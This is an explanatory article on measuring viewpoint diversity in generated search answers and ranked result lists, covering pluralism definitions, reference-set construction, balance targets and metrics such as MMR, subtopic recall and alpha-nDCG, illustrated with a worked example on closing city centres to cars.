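# Measuring viewpoint diversity in generated answers and in ranked search results

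## What there is to measure in a ranked list and in a single answer

Viewpoint diversity is the extent to which search results or a written answer present the different positions that people hold on a debatable question. Here, a viewpoint is a position together with the reason for it, and a stance is the position alone. For example, "Schools should require uniforms" is a stance, and adding "because uniforms hide differences in family income" makes it a viewpoint.

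Researchers designed most measures of viewpoint diversity for ranked lists of web pages. Search engines now often put a single written answer above the list or in place of it, so evaluators need a way to score the viewpoints in one text that also allows a fair comparison with a list. They also need to find out whether the training that makes language models helpful narrows the range of viewpoints in their answers.

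### From ranked pages to a written answer

A search engine keeps an index of web pages and sorts the matching ones for each query. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists some of the factors behind the order: the words of the query, the relevance and usability of pages, the expertise of sources, and the searcher's location and settings. The weights vary; for example, freshness counts for more when someone searches for current news. The first page of results usually has about ten links, each with a title and a snippet of text.

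A ranked list preserves disagreement fairly well because each link leads to a page with its own author. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) labelled Google's top ten results for yes-or-no questions as affirmative, negative or mixed. All ten had the same label for only 16% of the queries. Draws (2023), in *Understanding Viewpoint Biases in Web Search Results*, calls a list viewpoint-diverse when its results all concern the same topic and it gives equal attention to every existing viewpoint. Equal attention is hard to achieve because people look mostly at the top results and rarely go past the first page. A list with five pages on each side is still lopsided if one side fills the top five places. Draws also cites research in which searchers adopted whatever viewpoint dominated the high ranks.

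*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) defines generative search engines as systems that retrieve sources relevant to a query and generate a summary of them. They use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model draws on retrieved text when it writes. In its guide for website owners, Google describes an extra first step, "query fan-out", in which the model turns one question into several related searches. A question about a lawn full of weeds might produce searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and weed prevention. Google's ranking systems fetch pages for these searches, and the model uses them to write a response with links to supporting pages. Some systems write the response first and then look for supporting pages.

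Gienapp, Scells and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval*, compare generating an answer with what a person does when searching: formulate a query, select sources, read them, and combine what they contain. The last three steps are mostly left to the reader of a ranked list, but a generative system takes them over. This matters a good deal for viewpoint diversity, since someone who skips an opposing page in a list has at least seen its title.

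Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, observed the intermediate steps. They sent 651 questions about home internet service to GPT-5.4 nano, a small ChatGPT model, through its programming interface, which returns the searches and the retrieved pages along with the answer. The model wrote about four searches per question, consulted 26 pages on average and cited three. All 22,315 links it cited led to pages that its own searches had returned. The numbers may not hold for political questions or larger models, since the study used commercial questions and a small model, but the order of the steps probably does.

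### Where viewpoints drop out

A viewpoint can be missing from the pages the system retrieves, the pages it cites, or the text it writes.

Retrieval comes first, and a one-sided set of pages is hard to correct later. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* that a model can only reason over what it receives. They cite a benchmark by Chen and Choi on which retrieval systems found every perspective in only 40% of cases. This is partly because these systems match pages to queries by similarity of meaning. Pages for and against school uniforms use much the same vocabulary, so matching by similarity does not favour whichever side is missing. Results can also be skewed when a model rewrites the user's question as a search. In the study of home internet questions, 28% of ChatGPT's searches contained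 a brand that the user had not named. A model that rewrote a neutral question about uniforms as "benefits of school uniforms" would presumably narrow the range of views in a similar way.

The next step narrows 26 pages to three. Chen and Koudas found that the model cited 44% of the pages at the top of its own ranking and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. Among pages at equal rank, Reddit threads had 0.3 times the odds of being cited, and comparison pages had 0.34 times. They did not label viewpoints, but people disagree openly in forums and comparisons, so a similar pattern on contested questions could reduce viewpoint diversity more than the raw numbers suggest.

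The text of an answer also needs measuring, because a system can retrieve and cite both sides and still merge them into what Agrawal and colleagues call an "artificial consensus". For example, an answer about school uniforms could cite three pages in favour and three against but argue only in favour, using the opposing pages just for a date and the number of schools that have a uniform rule.

Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, tried to measure this gap between citing a page and using it. Their influence score combines how often an answer refers to a page, how early it does so, in how many paragraphs, and how much wording the two texts share. Over roughly 600 prompts, Perplexity cited 16.4 pages per prompt with a mean influence of 0.06, while ChatGPT cited 6.9 pages with a mean influence of 0.27. Some of that difference is surely arithmetic, because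 an answer with fewer sources has more room for each. The score also depends on shared wording, so it would understate the influence of an argument that the model paraphrased thoroughly. Even so, a link is clearly weak evidence that an answer uses the linked page's argument. Citation counts are also fragile, since 96% of the answers Chen and Koudas got through Perplexity's programming interface contained no citation.

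An answer can also contain things that no cited page supports. In the home internet study, 46% of ChatGPT's unprompted brand mentions had no cited page that named the brand. The claim that a model works only with what it receives is therefore a little too strong, since it also writes from memory. A viewpoint might enter an answer that way, and an evaluator who looked only at the citations would miss it.

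In *DIVERGE*, Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) tested the effect of making retrieved pages more varied. Using four language models, they re-ranked pages for variety, shuffled them and searched with several rewrites of the question. They scored the output from 0 to 1 on diversity of meaning and quality combined. Ordinary RAG scored between 0.08 and 0.17, depending on the model and the question set, and all three techniques together scored between 0.13 and 0.27, a real but small gain. The experiment compared ten answers to the same question with one another, so it is better evidence about repetition between answers than about omissions within one.

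### Why list measures do not transfer directly

Kirsten and colleagues write that the established criteria for ranked lists "do not directly apply" to a single synthesised response. Some of the reasons are easier to work around than others.

List measures typically discount an item according to its position, on the assumption that fewer people look at the eighth result than at the first. An answer has no ranks, but its sentences have an order, and Gienapp and colleagues propose a reading model in which people start at the top, pay less attention as they go, and stop once they have what they need. They leave it to experiments with readers to determine how fast attention fades over a few paragraphs and whether the logarithmic discount common for lists suits a text.

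An answer also has no fixed units, whereas the unit in a ranked list is the page. An evaluator has to divide the answer first, perhaps by citation, by sentence, or into smaller statements, and the choice affects the score. For example, the sentence "Supporters cite lower clothing costs and less bullying, while opponents object to the price of the uniforms and the loss of self-expression" contains four viewpoints. A procedure that assigns one label to each sentence would count it as a single mixed item, but a list might need four pages to present the same material.

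The loss of separate authors is harder to fix. Ten search results usually come from ten people or organisations, each making their own case in their own words. A generated answer reports them all in one voice, and it can present one side's reason as fact while introducing the other's with "some critics claim". A simple count treats the two viewpoints alike, although readers may well give them different weight.

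Once assessors have labelled a web page, researchers can reuse the label for any search engine that returns the page, so they can test new ranking methods with little extra labelling. A generated answer, however, may be new each time. Kirsten and colleagues repeated questions that allowed only a yes, a no or a mixed reply. Between 9% and 27% of the replies, depending on the system, changed category within five minutes, even with the models' randomness set to zero wherever the researchers could control it. Scoring a system therefore requires repeated runs, because one answer is only a sample of what it might write.

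Gienapp and colleagues expect older measures that raise a list's score for each new subtopic to still work when applied to statements instead of pages, provided someone first defines what counts as a statement and decides how much its position should matter.

### Coverage, balance and variation between answers

"Diversity" in this literature can refer to quite different properties, and results that seem to conflict sometimes just measure different ones.

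Coverage is the share of relevant viewpoints that appear. If an evaluator's list contains four viewpoints on school uniforms and an answer mentions three, its coverage is 3/4, however briefly it mentions them.

Balance concerns how much of the reader's attention each viewpoint receives. An answer that has 180 words on the case that uniforms reduce bullying and 20 on the case that they suppress self-expression covers both, but splits its space 90 to 10. Whether that is a fault depends on what split the evaluator thinks is right, which may not be an equal one.

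Across-sample diversity is how much a model's answers differ when people ask it the same question many times. If ten people ask about school uniforms, and five get an answer arguing for them and five get an answer arguing against, the set of answers is varied, but each person has seen only one side.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, draw a related distinction between kinds of pluralism in language models, and later work uses their terms. They call an answer to a question "reasonable" if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The set of all reasonable answers to a question *x* is its Overton window, *W*(*x*), a name they adapt from political science. A response is *Overton-pluralistic* if it contains everything in *W*(*x*), which a single text can do by synthesising the whole set. This amounts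 to full coverage with the Overton window as the list of viewpoints. The definition sets no proportions, so a text could satisfy it and still be badly unbalanced.

A model is *distributionally pluralistic* with respect to a population *G* if it is as likely to give any response *y* as that population is:

P(model gives *y* | *x*) = P(a member of *G* gives *y* | *x*)

If 70% of a country's adults favour uniforms and 30% oppose them, a distributionally pluralistic model argues in favour in about 70% of its answers and against in about 30%, though every answer may be one-sided. A model that writes the same complete survey of the debate each time is Overton-pluralistic but fails the distributional test, and Sorensen and colleagues accept that the two aims may conflict. Variation alone does not satisfy the distributional definition, because a model that split its answers evenly would vary more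 than one that split them 70 to 30 but would represent this population worse. Sorensen and colleagues also define a steerable kind of pluralism, in which a model adopts a particular perspective on request.

Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and a careless decision creates false balance by presenting a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one. For distributional pluralism, someone must choose whose opinions the model should match. A faithful match also reproduces that population's harmful opinions, in proportion to how common they are.

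### Training for helpfulness

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. This objective rewards the model for matching how often people write one thing rather than another, so in principle it preserves some of the spread of opinion in the text. To make the model useful, developers then typically fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good responses, and afterward collect ratings of its outputs from people or other models. They train a separate reward model to predict the ratings, and adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. When the ratings come from people, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

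Nothing in this last stage requires the model to keep opinions in proportion. If raters slightly prefer one kind of answer, the model can score better by giving that kind nearly every time. For this reason, Sorensen and colleagues hypothesise that current training methods can reduce distributional pluralism, and their early tests on survey questions mostly support this. The effect on Overton pluralism is harder to predict, because raters might reward an answer for setting out several sides or for sounding confident. Training could even move the two in opposite directions. For example, if a model used to argue one side or the other at random and now gives everyone the same even-handed overview, its output has become less diverse across samples but more diverse within each answer.

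## Deciding which viewpoints count

Before scoring anything, an evaluator has to decide which questions to ask, how finely to divide the views on them, which views to expect, and how much attention each view deserves. None of these decisions has a single correct answer, and changing one can reverse a ranking of the same models.

### Choosing the questions

A question suits a viewpoint test if informed people still disagree about it. In *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results* (2023), Draws, Roy and colleagues started from a data set of arguments on controversial issues and kept topics that science cannot settle and that have legitimate arguments on both sides. They also wanted topics with different kinds of consequences, so they chose atheism (which mainly affects the person searching), intellectual property rights (businesses) and school uniforms (society). Without the rule about science,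 an evaluator would mark a system down for correctly giving only one answer on whether vaccines cause autism.

Few questions pass this test cleanly. Air monitors can help to settle the factual question of whether closing a city centre to cars reduces pollution, but not whether cleaner air is worth a longer trip to the shops. An evaluator who excluded every question with a factual part would have very few left, so a more practical test is whether people who agreed on the facts could still disagree about the answer.

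The wording of the query matters too. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found that models' answers covered fewer viewpoints once the user had revealed a belief. "Why should we ban cars from the centre?" is therefore a different test from "Should city centres be closed to private cars?" To account for this, Draws, Roy and colleagues asked 98 people which queries they would type, then used three neutral queries and one slanted towards each side for every topic.

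For one experiment, Mundada and colleagues kept only discussions with many contradictory opinions. This makes omissions easier to detect, but the scores may not apply to questions where people disagree more mildly.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an evaluator is testing the question "Should city centres be closed to private cars?" and has chosen five viewpoints to score against, called the reference set. A search engine returns ten results, each with one viewpoint, and a generative system writes a 200-word answer.

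| Viewpoint | Stance | Reason | Ranks in the search results | Words in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | For | Cleaner air and safer streets | 1, 2, 4, 9 | 60 |
| V2 | For | More public space | 3, 6 | 30 |
| V3 | Against | Harm to shops and deliveries | 5, 8 | 50 |
| V4 | Against | Harder access for disabled people and outlying residents | 10 | 0 |
| V5 | Conditional | Acceptable only after public transport improves | 7 | 40 |
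| Outside the set | – | – | None | 20 |

From top to bottom, the results express V1, V1, V2, V1, V3, V2, V5, V3, V1 and V4. The 20 words outside the reference set are a proposal to charge drivers to enter the centre instead of closing it.

### How finely to divide the views

The simplest scheme has two labels, for and against, and the evaluator must decide which one applies to V5. If V5 counts as support, the answer has 130 words for closing the centre and 50 against. If V5 counts as opposition, because it rejects closing the centre now, the answer has 90 words on each side.

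Adding a third label for conditional views removes that problem, but an answer can still get full coverage while omitting a viewpoint. This answer covers all three stances, so its coverage is 3/3 even though it never mentions disabled people. Its coverage of the five viewpoints is 4/5, which would fall to 4/6 if the evaluator split V4 into one viewpoint about disabled people and one about outlying residents.

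Giving a whole page one coarse label can also hide the range of viewpoints within it. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) labelled each search result as against, neutral or in favour, and acknowledged that an essay with very diverse perspectives could still count as "in favour" because of its conclusion. Comparing generated answers with search results would therefore be unfair if an evaluator gave each page one label but labelled each sentence of an answer separately. The answer would get credit for every opposing argument it mentioned, while the same arguments in the pages would not count.

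Some researchers grade stances by strength. *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (2020) uses the example question "Should Zoos Exist?" and places each document on a seven-point scale from −3 (extremely opposing) to 3 (extremely supporting). Such a scale can distinguish a list of mild supporters from a list of strong ones. It is less suited to conditional views. Someone who strongly wants cars out of the centre, but only after the buses improve, might be placed at 0 or 1, alongside people with little interest in the issue.

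Strength still leaves out the reason. Draws, Inel and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive Viewpoint Representations for a Deeper Understanding of User Interactions*, therefore combined the seven-point scale with a "logic of evaluation", the general kind of reason behind a stance. They took seven logics from communication science, each with its own idea of what is good:

- inspired: what is true, divine or amazing
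- popular: what people want
- moral: what is social and fair
- civic: what is legal and accepted
- economic: what is profitable and creates value
- functional: what works
- ecological: what is sustainable and natural

A text can use several logics at once. In the car example, V1 is ecological where it concerns air and perhaps moral or functional where it concerns safety. V3 is mainly economic and V4 is mainly moral.

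This scheme's seven categories work for any topic, so nobody has to write a new list for each question. But the categories are broad. "Small shops would close" and "the city would lose its parking income" are both economic arguments against closing the centre, so a score based on logics would treat an answer with one of them the same as an answer with both.

People also find the logics hard to apply. Draws, Inel and colleagues had 66 crowd workers label 169 tweets about atheism, Donald Trump and feminism, with six to eight workers per tweet. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The workers reached 0.69 on stance but no more than 0.23 on the logics. Two of the researchers separately labelled 34 of the tweets and did little better on the logics, with values below 0.07 for five of the seven. Even the stance scale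 may be too fine for labellers. The workers' combined labels matched the experts' labels with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.97 on whether a tweet was against, neutral or in favour, but only 0.53 on its exact point on the seven-point scale.

Training and discussion seem to help annotators agree. In the 2023 search study, six experts labelled 30 results, discussed their disagreements and revised their labels. Alpha was then 0.90 for stance and between 0.36 and 0.86 for the logics. These figures probably overstate the scheme's reliability, because the experts had already discussed those 30 results, and each then labelled a separate share of the other 943 alone.

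It's unclear how much readers notice the extra detail. Draws, Inel and colleagues showed 90 people two sets of six tweets about feminism, one chosen for variety in the strength of the stances and the logic behind them, the other only to include three tweets for and three against. People picked the set from the more detailed method 56% of the time, which was not statistically significant. The researchers then recruited 110 more people and dropped one set that contained four extreme tweets, and the figure rose to 61%. This is only weak evidence, because they decided to drop the set after seeing the results, and the difference was not significant when it was included.

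The unit used to count viewpoints can affect the result more than the choice of model. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, compared human book reviews with reviews by five language models. They split the human reviews of each book into sentences and grouped sentences with similar meanings into "aspects". They then grouped whole reviews into five "perspectives" according to which aspects each review combined. The table shows the share of human aspects and perspectives that appeared in the models' reviews when the researchers asked each model to write as a range of different people.

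| Model | Aspects covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 38.4% |
| OLMo2 1B | 75.6% | 39.5% |
| OLMo2 7B | 69.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT 4.1 | 65.5% | 50.4% |

The order of the models reverses completely. Gemini mentioned nearly everything human reviewers do, but combined it in much the same way each time. The perspective scores vary a lot from book to book, so the exact order in that column may not be stable. The gap between the columns is still large for most of the models. Held-out human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives, so the method alone does not explain the low scores.

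A similar problem is deciding how close in meaning two statements must be to count as the same. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, asked people and models for unusual uses of everyday objects. They counted a human response as covered if a model's response was within a set distance of it in meaning. With a strict distance, the models covered 21% as much as an equally large group of people did, and with a loose one they covered 60% as much. The models covered less than the people at every distance, but the size of the gap depended on the distance chosen.

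For most purposes, the best unit is probably a position with a specific reason, because it is the coarsest unit that would reveal that V4 is missing. Stance coverage is worth reporting alongside it, since labellers agree on stance far more reliably.

### Building the reference set

An evaluator could try to avoid a reference set by asking people which of two answers is more diverse. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) did this for 100 pairs of responses, with five annotators. But people cannot easily notice a viewpoint that both answers omit. Mundada and colleagues similarly note that annotators would have to know all the viewpoints already to judge coverage properly.

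The most direct approach is for experts to write the list. Sorensen and colleagues mention manual lists as one way to define the set of reasonable answers. An expert can include a serious argument that few people have heard of, and can word each entry precisely. However, a transport planner may overlook reasons that come from daily life, such as a night-shift worker's fear of walking to a distant car park. Ready-made lists from debate websites usually sort arguments into pro and con, which leaves no natural place for V5. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark that combines lists from the debate site Kialo with text from Reddit, derives its correct answers automatically from the opinions and stance labels. This makes it easy to extend, but any error in the lists carries over to the scores.

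Surveys let the public, rather than experts, determine which viewpoints count. Sorensen and colleagues suggest asking a population a question and grouping similar answers. This also estimates how many people hold each view, which neither experts nor debate sites can do. The main risk is missing the views of small groups. If 2% of residents use a wheelchair, a survey of 200 people would include about four wheelchair users, and a clustering method might discard their answers as noise. Surveys also tend to collect short answers from people who may not have thought much about the question, so the reasons they give can be less developed than those in a good article.

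Online discussions can supply the viewpoints, because people who argue there give their reasons without being asked. PluralEval, a framework by Mundada and colleagues, uses about 1,200 Reddit discussions from forums on economics, politics and personal disputes. A language model splits the comments into single opinions, clusters them and summarizes each cluster. The summaries give each discussion its own reference set, in the terms people use themselves, without anyone having to write it by hand. Another step checks which of the summaries a model's answer expresses.

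Reddit's users are not a cross-section of the public, though. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that they are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform. A Reddit discussion of car-free centres could easily lack the views of the older residents who depend most on being driven to the door.

Another reviewer asked whether the clusters were distinct, since "morally right" and "socially acceptable" might be the same opinion in different words. Mundada and colleagues answered that annotators had preferred their clusters to those of another method 65.5% of the time. This shows an improvement over the other method, but some duplicates could remain, and a coverage score counts each duplicated opinion twice.

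Mundada and colleagues also checked the matching step on 100 pairs of answers and opinions, and the judge model agreed with human raters 80% of the time. Most of the errors were lenient: the judge accepted opinions that were on the same topic but subtly different. They argue that comparisons between models remain valid because this leniency affects all of them. That holds only if the models' answers are equally vague. A lenient judge might give credit for V4 to a sentence such as "access may be harder for some people", so a model that writes many such sentences would gain more than one that makes specific claims.

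Majer and colleagues' method needs only a large collection of opinionated texts on the same subject, not a discussion. They used 1,000 reviews per book to form clusters of sentences and kept 500 for comparison. To check the clusters, they had GPT 4.1 pick out the one sentence in five that came from a different cluster, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. GPT 4.1 succeeded about 94% of the time when the other four sentences were the most typical of their cluster, and 72% to 77% when the researchers picked those four at random. But the method drops any sentence that fits no cluster, so it tends to lose the rarest views. Some clusters also mixed opposite sentiments about one topic. This flaw is minor for book reviews but could be serious for a political question, where "closing the centre would help shops" and "closing the centre would hurt shops" use nearly the same words.

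Full coverage may also be an unrealistic standard when a reference set comes from a sample of texts. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, a second group of people covered only 89% of the first group's responses. Yang and colleagues therefore divide a model's coverage by that of an equally large human sample, and other evaluators could sensibly do the same.

Finally, a language model can write the list for people to check. *Modular Pluralism* scores responses against lists of values from Value Kaleidoscope, a project in which GPT-4 wrote the values relevant to each situation and people reviewed their quality. This method is fast and works for questions that nobody has discussed online. However, reviewers will spot a bad entry more easily than a missing one. The list is also likely to omit many of the same viewpoints as the models under test, so a model could score well despite leaving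 them out.

Because these methods have different weaknesses, combining them is worthwhile. An evaluator might start with a model's list, add clusters from a survey or online discussions, and then ask people the policy would affect which viewpoints are missing. In the car example, the last step is the most likely to produce V4, and it might also produce the driving fee. The fee is a real proposal, so the 20 words outside the reference set may reflect a gap in the list rather than a fault in the answer.

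### How much attention each viewpoint should get

Measuring coverage requires only a reference set, but measuring balance also requires a target distribution, which is the share of attention that each viewpoint should receive. V1 gets a third of the 180 words that the answer gives to listed viewpoints. That is too much if all five viewpoints should get equal shares of 20%, but too little if the shares should follow public opinion and 40% of residents hold V1.

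Draws, Roy and colleagues chose equal shares. They base this on the values of deliberative democracy, in which citizens weigh competing arguments before making up their minds, and they want to counteract searchers' tendency to adopt whatever view dominates the top results. Their ideal list is neutral on average, gives each of the seven points on the stance scale the same share, and spreads the kinds of reasons evenly within each stance. On this view, an argument should not get more room for being popular, since readers should judge it on its merits.

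Equal shares depend on how the evaluator divides the views. In the car example, the two opposing viewpoints together get 40% of the attention. Splitting V4 in two would raise the opposition's share to 50%, even though nobody's opinion had changed. An evaluator can prevent this by dividing attention equally among the stances first and then among the reasons within each stance. But then V5, the only conditional viewpoint, gets a third of the attention, twice as much as any other viewpoint.

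Setting each viewpoint's share by its popular support avoids this problem, because splitting a viewpoint also splits its supporters. It also suits readers who want to know what other people think. One of PluralEval's reviewers objected that the framework mostly treats an opinion from a handful of comments the same as a far more popular one. Mundada and colleagues replied that recent work on Overton pluralism usually ignores popularity, and that other experiments in the paper did test whether models could identify which opinions had more votes. Both have a point, since the reviewer was asking about balance and the framework's main score measures coverage.

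A popularity target is only as accurate as the count it is based on. Draws, Roy and colleagues note that existing measures often expect the top results to mirror the full set of available documents, but a count of documents can reflect who publishes most. Supporting pages were more common for all three of their topics, so a proportional target would have preserved that tilt. Surveys count people, but imprecisely. If 5% of 400 respondents hold V4, the true figure could plausibly be from 3% to 7%, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends carrying such ranges into the evaluation. More fundamentally, V4 concerns people who would bear a heavy burden, and their small number is a poor reason to give their view only 10 words out of 200.

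The third option is to set shares by the strength of the evidence. The main argument for it is that false balance can leave readers thinking experts are evenly split when they are not. Draws, Roy and colleagues accept this objection to their own target, equal representation. They warn that it could harm people or help spread false information on health questions where only one viewpoint is scientifically correct.

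One reply is to exclude such questions from the test, as they did. This works for whether vaccines cause autism, but not for mixed questions, where a false claim can appear as the reason for a reasonable position. For example, someone could oppose closing the centre to cars because they believe exhaust is harmless. A target based on popularity would not exclude the false claim either if many people believe it.

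Another reply is that mentioning a view does not require giving it equal space or treating it as equally likely. An answer can report that some people think exhaust is harmless, and add that the evidence is against them. A coverage score allows this, but an equal-shares score would penalise the answer for giving that view less space. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests a compromise in which each perspective has a probability of being valid, so an evaluator need not fully include or exclude doubtful views.

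Some people also worry that language models will produce false balance on their own when a user seems to doubt the science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models and found that they did not. A Llama model asserted the scientific consensus about three times as strongly when the user was sceptical, and hedging did not increase significantly in the experiment. This is somewhat reassuring about those models, but the experiment did not test what would happen if developers trained a model to score well on equal shares.

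Evidence has its own limits as a target, because somebody has to grade it and many local policies have little evidence to grade. Evidence also cannot rank values. Traffic studies might establish how much cleaner the air would be and how much trade the shops would lose, but not how many lost customers a given improvement in air quality is worth.

For a question like this one, it seems best to use evidence to exclude or flag reasons that rest on false claims when drawing up the reference set, and then to give the remaining viewpoints equal shares. Where reliable survey figures exist, an evaluator can calculate a second score using them as the target. If a system looks balanced on one target and biased on the other, the disagreement is about what balance means, and more data on the system will not resolve it.

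## Measuring how many viewpoints a ranked list covers

Search researchers developed the standard coverage measures between about 2003 and 2011, mostly for queries that didn't involve opinions. The measures count "subtopics", "nuggets" or "intents" in a ranked list. An evaluator can apply them to a debatable question by counting viewpoints instead, though this works better for some measures than for others.

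### Why search research began to reward variety

Early measures of search quality scored each page separately, so a list of ten copies of one good page would get full marks. Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty (2003), in *Beyond Independent Relevance*, object that a relevant page may be useless to someone who has just read another page with the same content. Such repetition is common on the web. Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, cite research which found that more than 17% of the pages in a large .gov collection were essentially duplicates of others.

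Pages can also be redundant without being copies. In *Summarization*, Goldstein and Carbonell imagine a reporter who searches a news archive for airline disasters. The first 33 articles are about the crash of TWA flight 800 near Long Island. All are relevant, but the reporter may give up before reaching an article about another disaster.

The other reason for variety was ambiguity. "UPS" can mean a parcel company, a backup power supply or the University of Puget Sound, and a search engine can't tell which one the searcher wants. The safest response is a list with results for each meaning. Clarke and colleagues call the need to avoid repetition "novelty" and the need to cover several meanings "diversity".

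Measures that assume each searcher wants only one thing are a poor fit for viewpoints. A debatable question is more like the reporter's search than the search for "UPS", where someone tracking a parcel has no use for the university's home page. Someone who asks whether to close a city centre to cars may well want to read all five viewpoints.

Tang, Shi and colleagues write in *Uncovering the Bigger Picture* that most news retrieval systems still put textual relevance first, which leads to redundant results and few viewpoints.

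### Maximal marginal relevance

The first widely used remedy was a way of re-ordering results rather than a measure. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, build the list one page at a time. At each step they add the page with the highest maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which rewards similarity to the query and penalises similarity to any page already chosen:

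next page = the *D* in *R* \ *S* that maximises λ · Sim₁(*D*, *Q*) − (1 − λ) · max Sim₂(*D*, *D′*) over all *D′* in *S*

Here *Q* is the query, *R* is the set of retrieved pages, and *S* is the set of pages already chosen. The rule gives the ordinary relevance ranking when λ is 1, and picks the pages that differ most from one another, regardless of relevance, when λ is 0.

Suppose the first page chosen for the car question is about clean air, and λ is 0.5. A second clean-air page has a relevance of 0.8 and a similarity to the first page of 0.9, so it scores 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05. A page about shops has a relevance of only 0.6 but a similarity to the first page of 0.3, so it scores 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 and takes second place.

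Goldstein and Carbonell tried the rule on a search for Brazil's external debt in a collection of Reuters articles. Two copies of one article started in 8th and 9th place. With λ at 0.7, the first copy moved up to 6th and the second fell to 19th out of 20. They also gave five undergraduates both kinds of ranking, and four chose MMR for a final search task. They suggest starting with λ around 0.3 to survey a subject, then raising it to about 0.7 to focus on one part.

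MMR needs no reference set, so it is easy to use on any query. But it measures only how similar two texts are, not whether they express different viewpoints. It might reject an opposing page as a repeat because of the shared vocabulary, yet admit two clean-air pages that are worded differently.

### Subtopic recall

Zhai and colleagues proposed the simplest coverage measure, subtopic recall:

S-recall at *K* = (different subtopics in the first *K* pages) / (subtopics in the reference set)

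S-recall at rank *K* increases with each new subtopic that appears in the first *K* results. For the car question, each viewpoint is a subtopic and the reference set has five. The first three results express V1, V1 and V2, so S-recall at 3 is 2/5 = 0.4. The next two add V3, which gives 3/5 = 0.6 at rank 5. V5 appears at rank 7 and raises the score to 0.8, and V4 appears at rank 10 and raises it to 1.0.

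The example list scores 0.4 at rank 3, where the highest possible score is 0.6 because each page expresses one viewpoint. To account for such limits, Zhai and colleagues also define subtopic precision, which divides the number of pages an ideal list needs to reach a given recall by the number the actual list needs. An ideal list covers three of the five viewpoints in three pages, while the example list takes five, so its subtopic precision is 3/5 = 0.6 at a recall of 0.6. An ideal list covers all five viewpoints in five pages, while the example list takes ten, so its subtopic precision is 5/10 = 0.5 at full recall.

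Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure directly penalises repetition. Once a list has covered a viewpoint, further pages on it affect either score only by delaying other viewpoints. S-recall at *K* also ignores the order of the first *K* pages, so moving V4 from rank 10 to rank 1 would not change S-recall at 10.

The measure also cannot count viewpoints that are missing from its reference set. Zhai and colleagues used 20 topics, each with 7 to 56 subtopics, from TREC, a US series of search evaluations. For "applications of robotics", assessors found 35 subtopics by reading pages that participating systems had retrieved, so the list could not include an application that no system found. A reference set of viewpoints made this way would likewise omit any viewpoint that no system found.

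### Alpha-nDCG

Clarke and colleagues wanted a score that also takes account of order and repetition. They treat what a searcher needs as a set of nuggets, small pieces of information that a page either contains or lacks. The first page with a nugget gets full credit for it, and each later page with the same nugget gets less. The gain of the page at rank *k* is:

*G*(*k*) = Σᵢ *J*(*k*, *i*) · (1 − α)^*r*(*i*, *k* − 1)

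*J*(*k*, *i*) is 1 if an assessor judged that the page contains nugget *i*, and 0 otherwise. The exponent *r*(*i*, *k* − 1) is the number of earlier pages that contain that nugget. A repeated nugget gets full credit when α is 0 and none when α is 1.

The penalty comes from a model of assessor error in which α is the probability that a page really contains a nugget the assessor has marked. The probability that the searcher still needs the nugget is 1 − α after one marked page and (1 − α)² after two. Evaluators can also treat α as a setting for how strongly to discourage repetition.

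Alpha-DCG (discounted cumulative gain) is the sum of these gains, each divided by log₂(1 + *k*), the usual discount for position. With α at 0.5, the first five results in the car example score as follows.

| Rank | Viewpoint | Earlier pages with it | Gain | log₂(1 + rank) | Discounted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V1 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | V1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.585 | 0.315 |
| 3 | V2 | 0 | 1 | 2.000 | 0.500 |
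| 4 | V1 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.322 | 0.108 |
| 5 | V3 | 0 | 1 | 2.585 | 0.387 |
| Total | | | | | 2.31 |

An ideal top five would have a different viewpoint at every rank, so every gain would be 1. Its total is 1.000 + 0.631 + 0.500 + 0.431 + 0.387 = 2.95. Dividing the actual total by the ideal one gives the normalised score, alpha-nDCG, which is 2.31 / 2.95 = 0.78.

The cutoff affects the score considerably. At rank 10, the list has an alpha-DCG of 3.31 and the best ordering of the same ten pages has 3.56, so alpha-nDCG rises to 0.93. This is close to the maximum of 1, even though V4 is in last place.

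Normalising can also hide a gap in the collection, because the ideal list uses only pages that exist. If no page expressed V4, the fifth page of the ideal list would have to repeat a viewpoint. The ideal total at rank 5 would fall to 2.76, and the same five results would score 0.84 instead of 0.78. A high alpha-nDCG therefore means that a system ordered the available pages well. S-recall against a fixed reference set would still show the missing viewpoint, so it makes sense to report both.

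Rewarding novelty can change which techniques seem to work. Clarke and colleagues tested pseudo-relevance feedback, which adds words from the top results to the query and searches again. It improved scores when α was 0 but not when α was 0.5. At higher values, scores were lower than those of the original search, though not significantly.

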